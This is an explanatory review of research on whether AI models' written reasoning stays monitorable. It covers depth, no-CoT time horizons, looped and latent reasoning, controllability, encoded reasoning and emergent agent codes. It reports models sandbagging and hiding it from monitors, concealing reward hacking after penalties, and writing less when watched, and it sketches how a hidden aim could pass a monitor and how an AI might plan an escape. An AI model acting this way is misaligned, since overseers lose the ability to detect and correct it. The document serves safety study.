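L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Doubling d adds only 240, even though it makes the network roughly four times as large. Depth has grown slowly in open models, with Kimi-K3 a recent exception, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Developers have mostly let models write for longer instead of increasing their depth.

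The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if its symbols got their meanings in pretraining, even if reinforcement learning later garbles it. A model that had learned to write "kelp" for 84 would be as deep as one that wrote "84". They chose this rule so that a developer could work out a model's depth before training it. Low depth therefore limits what a model can do between tokens but doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the tokens. High depth can also be misleading, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores high because it performs long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

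### Timing the unwritten work

Researchers measure no-CoT ability by making a model answer immediately and checking that it wrote no reasoning first. They then compare its results with how long people need for the same problems. The usual summary is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving.

Researchers find the horizon by fitting a curve. If h is the horizon and s is how steeply success falls as problems get longer, the chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes is:

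p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

One fit for Astra gives h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.554. On that curve, Astra solves 80% of problems that take a person 1.5 minutes, 50% of those that take 18.7 minutes, and about 20% of those that take nearly four hours. Because the curve is shallow, small changes in the data can move the 50% point a lot.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, the safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes in December 2025 and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The horizon is measured in human time, and Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take the median AIME competitor. Greenblatt acknowledges that timing real people would be better.

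In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he gave Opus 4.5 meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, before it answered. Its score on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. In other researchers' tests, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, so newer models seem to have learned to use the extra computation.

A broader 2026 study, *Think Fast*, estimated a no-chain-of-thought time horizon of 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a range from under a minute to about an hour. According to a follow-up by the same group, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the median forecast in *Think Fast* was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and the study expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

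In September 2026, AISI estimated that Astra could, without writing out its reasoning, solve mathematics problems that take a person 30 minutes. OpenAI included the estimate in Astra's system card. Greenblatt's trend would have reached only about 7 minutes by then, so Astra may have reached 30 minutes more than three years early. This comparison is loose because he used a different group of people as his standard. In December, AISI put the figure at about 40 minutes for a student who is strong at mathematics competitions, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models it had tested earlier, 凤凰网 reports.

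### How large was Astra's jump?

The follow-up to *Think Fast* tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Too few tasks were hard enough to show where Astra starts to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then invented ten more sets of problems, 2 to 96 hours long, and assumed that Astra would get every one wrong. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

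One reader objected that the assumption contradicted the curve's prediction and asked for evidence. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would probably fail very long ones. That is reasonable, but the result still depends heavily on data that nobody collected. When the researchers instead removed the sets with near-perfect scores, the estimate fell to 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. Their rough judgment is 15 to 40 minutes.

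A direct comparison with GPT-5.5 avoids both the curve and the human times. These are some of the scores without written reasoning, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science | 64 | 89 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Cause-and-effect reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
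| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average gain was 19.5 points. Many of the largest gains came on tasks that require several dependent steps. The researchers told Astra to answer from immediate recall and gave other models a different instruction, which may have helped Astra a little.

AISI warned that Astra may have been trained on some of the test problems. The same could be true of the broader set, because many of its tests are public. But memorised answers are less likely to explain perfect scores on chains of up to ten look-ups, or gains on so many kinds of task. Some of the jump is almost certainly real, even if the 40-minute figure is several times too high.

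Filler also helped Astra in competition mathematics, where 500 counting tokens before the answer raised its score by another 12 points. But filler lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming.

### Does better prediction make reasoning less legible?

Pretraining rewards a model for working things out in a single pass, because people often write down results without showing how they got them. Suppose a web page gives the baker's problem, followed by "Answer: 9". The model has to predict the 9 straight away. If training raises the probability it gives that token from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on the token, −log p, falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Unless the model has memorised the page or guessed well, it can improve that much only by doing the sums internally.

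This may partly explain the link OpenAI found in November between lower perplexity and better reasoning without text. In a December post, draganover collected further evidence that the perplexities of base models (models before any later training) correlate strongly with how well the models developers make from them reason without a chain of thought. The post argues that improving perplexity therefore makes models harder to monitor through their chains of thought, and calls on every leading laboratory to publish the relationship between the two measures, as OpenAI has.

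The link between perplexity and no-CoT ability is plausible and seems fairly consistent. Perplexity may not be the direct cause, since developers lower it with more computation, larger networks and better data, any of which could improve unwritten reasoning. Perplexity is also averaged over all tokens, so it can hide large gains on a few of them. If one token in every thousand is an answer like the baker's 9, the improvement described above would lower a perplexity of 8 only to about 7.98. Two models with almost the same perplexity could therefore differ a lot in what they can work out without writing it down.

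It is less certain that greater no-CoT ability makes reasoning less legible. A model that can do more internally can write less, but it may still write out steps it doesn't need to. It may also depend on text as much as before for its hardest problems. Suppose one model has a horizon of 6 minutes without text and 5 hours with it, while its successor has horizons of 40 minutes and 40 hours. The successor can solve many more problems without text, but the longest problems it can solve with text are 60 times as long as the longest it can solve without it, up from 50 times. Researchers would have to track both horizons on the same kinds of problem to find out whether models are starting to do their hardest reasoning without text. OpenAI calls no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

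Astra does seem to skip some of the writing it no longer needs, since its shorter chains of thought account for most of its drop in monitorability. This is good evidence that a model may write less when it needs less text, but it doesn't show that Astra has stopped writing out its work on problems it can't solve internally.

This distinction is less reassuring about misconduct, because the harmful part of a long task may be short. In the discussion of the Astra estimates, one reader argued that a person needs only about four minutes to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help. A model could repeat such thinking many times during a long task. Another reader thought that even an hour's worth of unwritten thought was too little for ambitious long-term plans if companies monitored their models competently, but found the trend extremely concerning.

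The standard transformer architecture makes it hard to join many short stretches of unwritten reasoning into one long plan, because the whole sequence has to fit within the network's depth. To build on a conclusion beyond that depth, the model has to write something down or work the conclusion out again.

### Replacing words with numbers

Developers could remove this limit by letting a model reason in its activations over many steps, which is called latent reasoning. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model doesn't write a token at each step. Its final activations, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, are fed back into the network as its next input. The model can repeat this many times before it returns to ordinary text.

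A 60-layer network that has 100 of these thoughts can run about 6,000 layers in sequence without producing a word. Each thought can also carry far more information than a token. A thought made up of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits, compared with fewer than 17 for a token. A network probably wouldn't use all of that space.

Training can push latent thoughts away from human concepts more directly than it can push words. When a model writes tokens, reinforcement learning makes existing tokens more or less likely. With latent thoughts, an algorithm can work backwards from the final result and make tiny changes to the numbers, in whatever direction helps the next step. Sheffield and colleagues see no reason to expect the resulting numbers to match anything a person would understand. Even some fairly small hypothetical models that reason in latent thoughts would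 be much deeper than the largest open models that reason in text.

Latent reasoning can still be partly legible. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, passing lists of numbers from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, partly because its design pulls those numbers towards the ones that represent actual tokens. According to the paper, a different design or a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning could make later models much harder to read.

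### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer departs less from the usual design. Geiping and colleagues published a well-known version with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. The model passes text through some ordinary layers and then through a block of middle layers. It feeds the block's output back into the same block for a chosen number of loops, a technique also called recurrent depth. The last layers then turn the result into a token, which the model writes as usual.

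The number of layers the model runs in sequence for each token is:

effective layers = fixed layers + loops × layers in the block

The model has 10 layers that run once and a block of 25 that runs four times, so it has the weights of a 35-layer network but runs 110 layers. Running the block eight times would bring this to 210 without adding weights, though each token would need almost twice as much computation.

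A looped model still has to write a token after its last loop, so looping usually lets it do more serial computation between tokens, but only a limited amount. This limit holds only if early loops can't read what late loops computed for previous tokens. If they could, results would pass from late loops back to early ones without being written as text, and the number of serial steps done without text could grow with every token.

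Looping doesn't always make a model deeper. Sheffield and colleagues point out that two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. But a developer can easily add more loops.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) tested whether extra loops make a model harder to monitor. It used two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, because researchers can change the number of loops after training. The larger model has 48 layers, so its usual four loops give it 192 effective layers, and eight loops give it 384.

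In five of the eight tasks, the question included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged this cue and relied on it. For the stress tests, the researchers told the tested model not to mention the cue, or told it to avoid detection by a monitor that would flag any mention.

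The score is the share of correct answers in which the monitor spotted the cue, divided by the share of correct answers that the cue accounted for. If the monitor spotted the cue in 50% of correct answers and the cue accounted for 75% of them, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 67%. Scores above 100% count as 100%.

When the smaller model was told not to mention the cue, its monitorability score fell on three of the eight tasks as the number of loops rose from four to eight. The score dropped from 78% to 42% in logic, from 41% to 24% in science and from 54% to 44% in engineering, and stayed about the same on the other five tasks. Accuracy mostly held up, and neither changes in accuracy nor the length of the text fully explained the drops. In some examples, the models with more loops treated the user's guess as a separate check on their answer, or left it out.

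These results are suggestive, but they come from very small models, and the logic test had only 50 questions. The falls were also clearest when the models were told to hide something, so the extra loops may have helped them follow that instruction rather than made them disclose less of their own accord. Ouro normally uses four loops, so some of the change at eight could come from running it in an unusual way.

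Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth. They found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor, although the models also differed in training data and methods. If looping does make models harder to monitor, the number of loops probably matters more than the looped design.

### How deep is Astra?

In early September 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt responded that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Hashim (2026) in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in activations instead of words. But a week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*,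 still described Astra's architecture as a rumour and questioned whether looping had anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the concerns by saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If so, Astra can't be using a method like Coconut for long stretches, since 100 latent thoughts would multiply its depth by about 100. The more extreme fears about neuralese therefore look wrong for this model.

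Astra could still be much deeper than the models it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, think OpenAI's best earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, Astra's predecessor 70 and Astra 190, Pachocki's statement would be true and Astra would be 2.7 times as deep as its predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think a twofold or threefold increase is possible. They say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but think greater depth may have contributed significantly.

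Such an increase probably wouldn't explain the whole jump in no-CoT ability. If the horizon rose in proportion to depth, it would go from 6 minutes to between 12 and 18, not to 40. But nobody knows whether the relationship is proportional, and many of Astra's biggest gains came on tasks with several dependent steps, where extra depth should help most. Better pretraining could account for the rest. OpenAI is confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The architecture could still have affected unwritten reasoning, since OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes can improve it.

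Much of the worry is about later models. Ordinary transformers gain depth slowly, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling it through looping would equal years of normal growth. A developer with a looped model could go much further by adding loops. Each token would then take more computation, which sets some limit, but a company might accept that if its competitors' models were getting better that way.

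Constantin reports that Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, and he co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures publish their models' depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's statement nearly does this, but it uses GPT-4 as the reference, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

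## Can models control or disguise what their written reasoning shows?

Some models can now change the wording of their reasoning on request, which OpenAI's models could hardly do at the start of 2026. In March, the best of 13 leading models followed instructions about its chain of thought only about 15% of the time. By September, GPT-6 Astra was following such instructions in most of its medium-length chains. Greater capability probably contributed, but training clearly matters too, because an older Gemini model has even more control than Astra. Training that penalises what a model writes can also teach it to leave things out, even without making it more capable. Hiding long reasoning inside unrelated text is much harder, and no leading model has done it reliably in a public test.

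### Following instructions about the reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well models follow instructions about their reasoning. It did not directly test whether models can disguise their reasoning, which would require a model with a hidden goal and a reason to conceal it.

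The study's test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a question from an existing test with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain keyword. The score is the share of chains that comply. In the baker's problem, for example, a model might have to work out the number of bags without writing the word "rolls". A chain that reads "7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 39 = 45, 45 ÷ 5 = 9" would comply without hiding any of the calculation. A model with a high score can therefore control how it writes its reasoning, but may not be able to conceal anything important.

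The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had usually understood the instruction, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it, but kept failing. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) notes that models readily follow such instructions in their final answers. Models did slightly better when OpenAI told them someone was monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low as models improved.

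Controllability rose with model size in two families of open models, although the effect tapered off among the largest. It fell when models reasoned for longer and when they received further post-training. For example, the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Length has an effect partly because each additional sentence is another chance to break an instruction. If a model breaks an instruction in 2% of its sentences, it has a 67% chance of writing 20 sentences without breaking it, but only a 13% chance of writing 100. The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to explain. Models may gradually lose any habit of following instructions while they reason because training on mathematics rewards only correct answers.

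A small amount of training can raise these low scores. Nishimura-Gasparian (April 2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, even though the test's instructions differed from those in the examples. That is still low, but a developer could easily include 240 such examples in training by accident, for instance in text written by an earlier model.

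### From 1.7% to 60.9%

About six months after the March study, controllability had risen sharply. In Astra's system card, OpenAI compared reasoning chains of similar length, because long ones are harder to control and Astra tends to write short ones. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported. The difference is probably larger in normal use, since Astra's chains are usually shorter than Sol's.

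OpenAI published the three models' reasoning on a physics question that came with an instruction to alternate capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether and how to comply, but otherwise reasoned as usual. Sol wrote less and ended up calculating mostly in symbols, but never met the requirement. Astra complied from the first word. All three answered the physics question correctly.

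In another example, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. The two older models wrote about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. Astra may not have needed any written reasoning to remember a name, so this example may not show that it can disguise its reasoning.

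In separate tests, AISI also found a large increase, with Astra following the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Both figures are well above OpenAI's, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. AISI found that even Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

Greater control can make monitoring much less effective. When OpenAI told the models to hide their sandbagging, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a separate test involving a forbidden attack, Astra wrote much less reasoning once it had information that a monitor would read it, although nobody had told it to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

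Most of these results show more about what Astra can do when told to than about what it does by default. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, Astra revealed less when OpenAI told it to be harder to monitor but, oddly, didn't reveal more when told to be easier to monitor.

### Why did the trend reverse?

Reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their written reasoning in the March study but increased it in Astra. OpenAI's November study also linked greater control to reinforcement learning, and to training on text written by models.

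These findings may be compatible, because the March result came from a small open model that practised only mathematics. Leading models now train on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following detailed instructions. If such training makes models pay closer attention to the prompt, as it probably did in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, they might become both more likely to mention a planted hint and better at following instructions about how to reason. The same training could then improve monitorability in ordinary use while giving the model more control over its text, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

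Training on model-written text could have a similar effect if the text includes reasoning that follows instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment suggests that a model wouldn't need many such examples. OpenAI found factors that can raise controllability, but its findings don't show how much each one contributed to Astra's jump.

### Claude and Gemini

The most capable models don't have the most control over their written reasoning, so controllability must depend on more than capability. Claude models had considerably more control than OpenAI's until Astra roughly caught up. Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought may partly explain Claude's lead. Among Claude models, the more capable Mythos class usually has more control than the Opus class, but on one version of the test the early Mythos Preview scored higher than the later Mythos 5.1.

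Google's models are a clearer exception. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any other current model in October 2026, including Astra. Less capable Gemini models also had more control than OpenAI's models. Researchers did not notice this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because CoT-Control did not exist yet. Another forum user, Rauno Arike, replied that Gemini 3.1 Pro also seems unusual in other ways, so it may be a poor guide to models in general.

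Among one company's models, the more capable ones often have more control over their written reasoning. Between companies, differences in training seem to matter more than capability, as they do for readability. Older Gemini models also scored high, so Astra's level of control was not new in the industry. But it was a large change for OpenAI, which had relied on low controllability as a reason to trust its monitoring.

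### More than one ability

An overall controllability score includes some instructions that have little to do with hiding anything, such as writing in capitals, which leaves all the content in place. Other instructions in the score could matter more, such as avoiding a word, since that might remove something a monitor needs.

Van Deventer and colleagues compared three kinds of control in 12 models. Some instructions told the model to add something, such as a number before each sentence. Others told it to change its style, such as by writing in Spanish or in capitals. The rest told it to leave out a particular word or any first-person expression. The researchers ranked the models on each of eight instructions and compared the rankings using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

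Models that were good at adding things to their reasoning were usually good at changing its style too, with an average correlation of 0.61 among those six instructions. The two instructions to leave something out had a correlation of 0.74 with each other, but an average correlation of −0.29 with the other six. A model that is better at adding things or changing style may therefore be slightly worse at leaving things out.

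The researchers then compared these rankings with how well a monitor could understand each model's reasoning, using six of the tests OpenAI had released. On physics problems where the monitor had to identify which theorems a model had used, models with more control over additions and style tended to be easier to monitor, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.74. Models that were better at avoiding a given word or the first person tended to be harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37 respectively. The pattern was similar but weaker on science questions with planted hints.

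The other four tests did not show this split clearly. On Scruples, the test about going along with the user, all eight kinds of control correlated with higher monitorability. On two other tests, most correlations were weak.

These results are tentative. With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 in either direction to be unlikely to be due to chance, and neither negative correlation on the physics test is that strong. Van Deventer and colleagues calculated 48 correlations, so two or three would probably reach that level by chance. Most models also scored close to the maximum for monitorability on the physics problems, so small errors could change their order. The study gives developers a good reason to report the kinds of control separately, but it doesn't show that restyling makes a model easier to monitor or that leaving out words makes it harder.

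Low scores may also underestimate the control that matters most for monitoring. Two of the open models that Van Deventer and colleagues examined begin almost every chain with "Okay", and when an instruction applies from the first word, they usually break it there. That failure is weak evidence about whether they could omit or distort something later in the chain.

Van Deventer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), who trained models on documents about monitoring. Models that had more control over their reasoning before this training were more likely to obscure it afterwards. Control over how sentences begin predicted this, but control over capital letters did not. Controlling how sentences begin counts as adding something, so the distinction between adding and leaving out is useful but incomplete.

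### When training penalises the reasoning

A model can also stop mentioning something in its reasoning because training has penalised it for mentioning it. This doesn't require a general ability to follow instructions about its reasoning, or an increase in capability.

Imagine a coding task that a model can solve honestly 30% of the time, or pass every time by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Passing earns 1 point. A grader also reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.5 points if it finds a plan to cheat. The average rewards are:

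| Behaviour | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating and writing about it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheating without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Before the penalty, silent and open cheating earn the same reward, so training favours neither. Afterwards, silent cheating earns twice as much as open cheating. A penalty of 0.8 would make open cheating earn less than honest work, but silent cheating would still earn the most. The penalty would work as intended only if the model had to write about cheating before doing it. Capability matters because a model that can do more without written reasoning has more ways to cheat silently.

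In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first demonstration that a large reasoning model can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. Their model often exploited flaws in coding tests and wrote openly about doing so. When they added a penalty for this kind of reasoning to the reward, the model cheated somewhat less at first. With enough training, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions, so a monitor that read the reasoning missed much of the misconduct. The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on chains of thought, even if this meant tolerating some visible bad behaviour.

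Google reported a similar effect in October 2026, in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The model did not mention about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the later 126, so silent shortcuts became roughly four times as common. The number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Shortcut language fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still acknowledged.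 A developer who watched only for such language would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, since greater skill from training should have affected both runs. But there was only one pair of runs, and the small model was not part of any Google product, so the figures do not show how much Gemini cheats without mentioning it.

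Accidental penalties do not always have a visible effect. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure of this kind to make models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect probably depends on how strong the penalty is and how often training applies it.

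A newer model may therefore disclose less than its predecessor because it needs to write less, because it is better at controlling what it writes, or because its developer penalised certain kinds of reasoning. OpenAI doubts that it penalised Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, but for many other models, outsiders don't know enough about the training to tell whether this happened.

### Reasoning hidden inside other text

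In steganographic reasoning, a model encodes the reasoning its answer depends on in text that appears to be about something else. If a model solved the baker's problem while writing about gardening, and its choice of words encoded the running totals of 84 and 45, a reader would see only text about gardening. Ciphered reasoning is easier to notice because it looks like code or nonsense. A monitor can tell that something is wrong even if it can't read the message.

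The paraphrase test can reveal hidden reasoning. If another model rewords the gardening passage, the totals will probably disappear and the answer will be wrong. Rewording the description of the desk probably wouldn't change Astra's answer about the masked man, because Astra is unlikely to have used that description.

The method can raise false alarms, because a careless rewrite may drop an ordinary step and make reasoning that contains no hidden code look suspicious. It would also miss any code that survived rewording.

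*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that language models can be trained to use encoded reasoning. The models performed better with the encoded text than without it, although human readers could not understand the steps. The researchers expected that more capable models would be more likely to develop this behaviour on their own.

They also found that, under the right conditions, rewording the text limited even the best codes they built to no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte. A total such as 84 takes 7 bits if it could be any whole number from 0 to 127. At that rate, a model would need more than two kilobytes of text, or roughly 400 English words, to pass one such number to itself, which would make long hidden calculations impractical.

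By 2025, researchers were testing how well leading models could disguise their written reasoning without extensive special training. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually could not hide even short messages from a monitor unless the researchers gave them extra help. Some could do simple encoded reasoning, but they could rarely make it look like ordinary work on another task. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) found that models that could accurately translate an unfamiliar cipher still did much worse at mathematics when they had to reason in it. They did better with ciphers that were common in their pretraining data, and improved only slowly with extra training on a cipher.

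These results suggest that models can understand a code much more easily than they can reason in it. They learn to reason from large amounts of ordinary language and have seen very little reasoning in rare ciphers. Disguising the reasoning adds another difficulty, because the model has to simultaneously solve the problem, encode each step and write a believable text about something else.

OpenAI found similar evidence when it tested whether Astra could secretly work on mathematics problems that it normally needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some problems that Sol mostly failed under the same conditions, but a monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning that it needs to write down.

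This test is more convincing than a search for suspicious text, which might miss a good disguise. If Astra had hidden the work successfully, it would have produced correct answers without setting off the monitor. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier than it would be in normal use. The test also measured what Astra can do now, without training that rewards hidden reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt's models learned to encode their reasoning only because training rewarded it.

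For now, Astra's greater control seems to help it mostly when it doesn't need the reasoning it leaves out. Changing the capitalisation of a calculation is much easier than doing the calculation inside a description of a desk. But models can do without a growing amount of written reasoning, so they could hide more even if they never learned steganography.

### Useful notes and a hidden aim

OpenAI infers that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require written reasoning. Critics object that even when a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning need not look suspicious.

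An agent choosing a supplier for a company might have a hidden preference for one candidate. It could write several pages of accurate notes on prices, delivery times and past complaints, then use them to find a standard by which its favourite looks best, and recommend that supplier. It would need the notes because it could not compare so many offers internally. But it would not need to write down its preference, and choosing a convenient standard may take only a step or two of reasoning.

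These notes mean what they appear to mean, with nothing encoded in them, so rewording them would not change the recommendation, and a monitor could read every line without finding anything false. OpenAI's mathematics test does not cover this case. Any mathematics in the reasoning there was out of place and revealed what the model was doing, whereas the notes in the supplier example are useful for both the assigned task and the hidden aim.

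A monitor that reads the chain of thought could still catch an agent that had to write out a long and obviously harmful plan. In the supplier example, watching actions would help if the agent had to do something clearly forbidden, such as altering a competitor's offer, but much less if its final action was a recommendation that an honest agent might also have made. Researchers could give a model a secret preference and check whether its choices shift towards the favoured option while its notes stay accurate. They would have to compare many decisions with and without the preference, since any single set of notes could look reasonable.

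## Do AI agents that talk to each other drift away from human language?

Agents often drift away from human language when developers train them together and reward them only for completing a task. Researchers showed this between 2017 and 2020, mostly with small neural networks, and found ways to prevent much of it. Large language models can now pass each other internal numbers instead of words, but only because engineers built a channel for it. Few experiments have varied the agents' ability, so there is little evidence on whether more capable agents drift more.

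### Many codes work equally well

The signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, is the simplest way to study how agents come to share a code. A sender sees the state of the world, such as which of five fruits is in a box, and sends one of five symbols. A receiver sees only the symbol and has to name the fruit. Both earn a point only if the receiver is right.

The sender can give each of the five fruits a different symbol in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. Each of these codes earns full reward if the receiver uses it too. Suppose the symbols are the words "apple", "pear", "plum", "fig" and "lime". Only one of the 120 codes gives every word its usual meaning, and it earns no more than a code in which "plum" means a fig. With ten fruits and ten words, there would be about 3.6 million codes, and only one would match English.

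Early accidents usually determine which code the agents learn. If the sender happens to send "plum" for a fig and the receiver happens to guess "fig", training makes both choices more likely next time. The pair can also adapt too closely to each other. *Emergent Communication* (2022) treated this as a form of overfitting and found that reducing it led to more structured codes.

### Codes learned from scratch

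Some early experiments seemed to show agents inventing codes that people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) found that this happened only under tight restrictions. In the paper's game, one agent sees an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, so there are 64 possible objects. The other agent can't see the object but knows which two properties it has to report, such as colour and shape. It asks two one-symbol questions, gets a one-symbol answer after each, and then names the two properties. A random guess would be right one time in 16.

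The agents trained on 80% of the objects and learned to answer perfectly in every version of the game. The other 20%, kept for testing, were new combinations of familiar properties. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own arbitrary pairs of symbols. The agents were right on only 25.6% of the new objects because they had not agreed on symbols for them.

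Kottur and colleagues then allowed only three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough for one symbol per property and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way: an answer's meaning depended on the question and the round, and they scored 38.5% on new objects. The code became compositional, with each symbol contributing a stable meaning, only when the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. The agents then always used one question symbol to ask about colour, and the answer "1" to it always meant blue. Their score rose to 74.4%. A person would still need a key to read this code, but it would have only 15 entries.

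Agents can also develop codes that work but use longer messages than necessary. In human languages, common words tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents would also use short messages for common inputs. A speaker had to identify one of 1,000 inputs to a listener, and the most common input came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, compared with 3.7 for the 1,000 most common English words. The agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs.

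The listener could tell long messages apart more easily, and the speaker faced no penalty for length. When the researchers added one, the average message fell to 7.2 symbols and common inputs got shorter messages. *LazImpa* (2020) got an efficient code by combining a "lazy" speaker, which avoids long messages, with an "impatient" listener, which tries to guess the meaning early. But these changes made the codes resemble human language only in their word lengths. The symbols were still arbitrary, and shortening a private code doesn't make it easier for an outsider to read.

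### Larger populations and harder tasks

These games were tiny, which might explain their strange codes. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) used about 1.6 million photographs and populations of up to 100 agents. A speaker described a photograph in ten symbols, and a listener had to pick it out from as many as 1,024 candidates.

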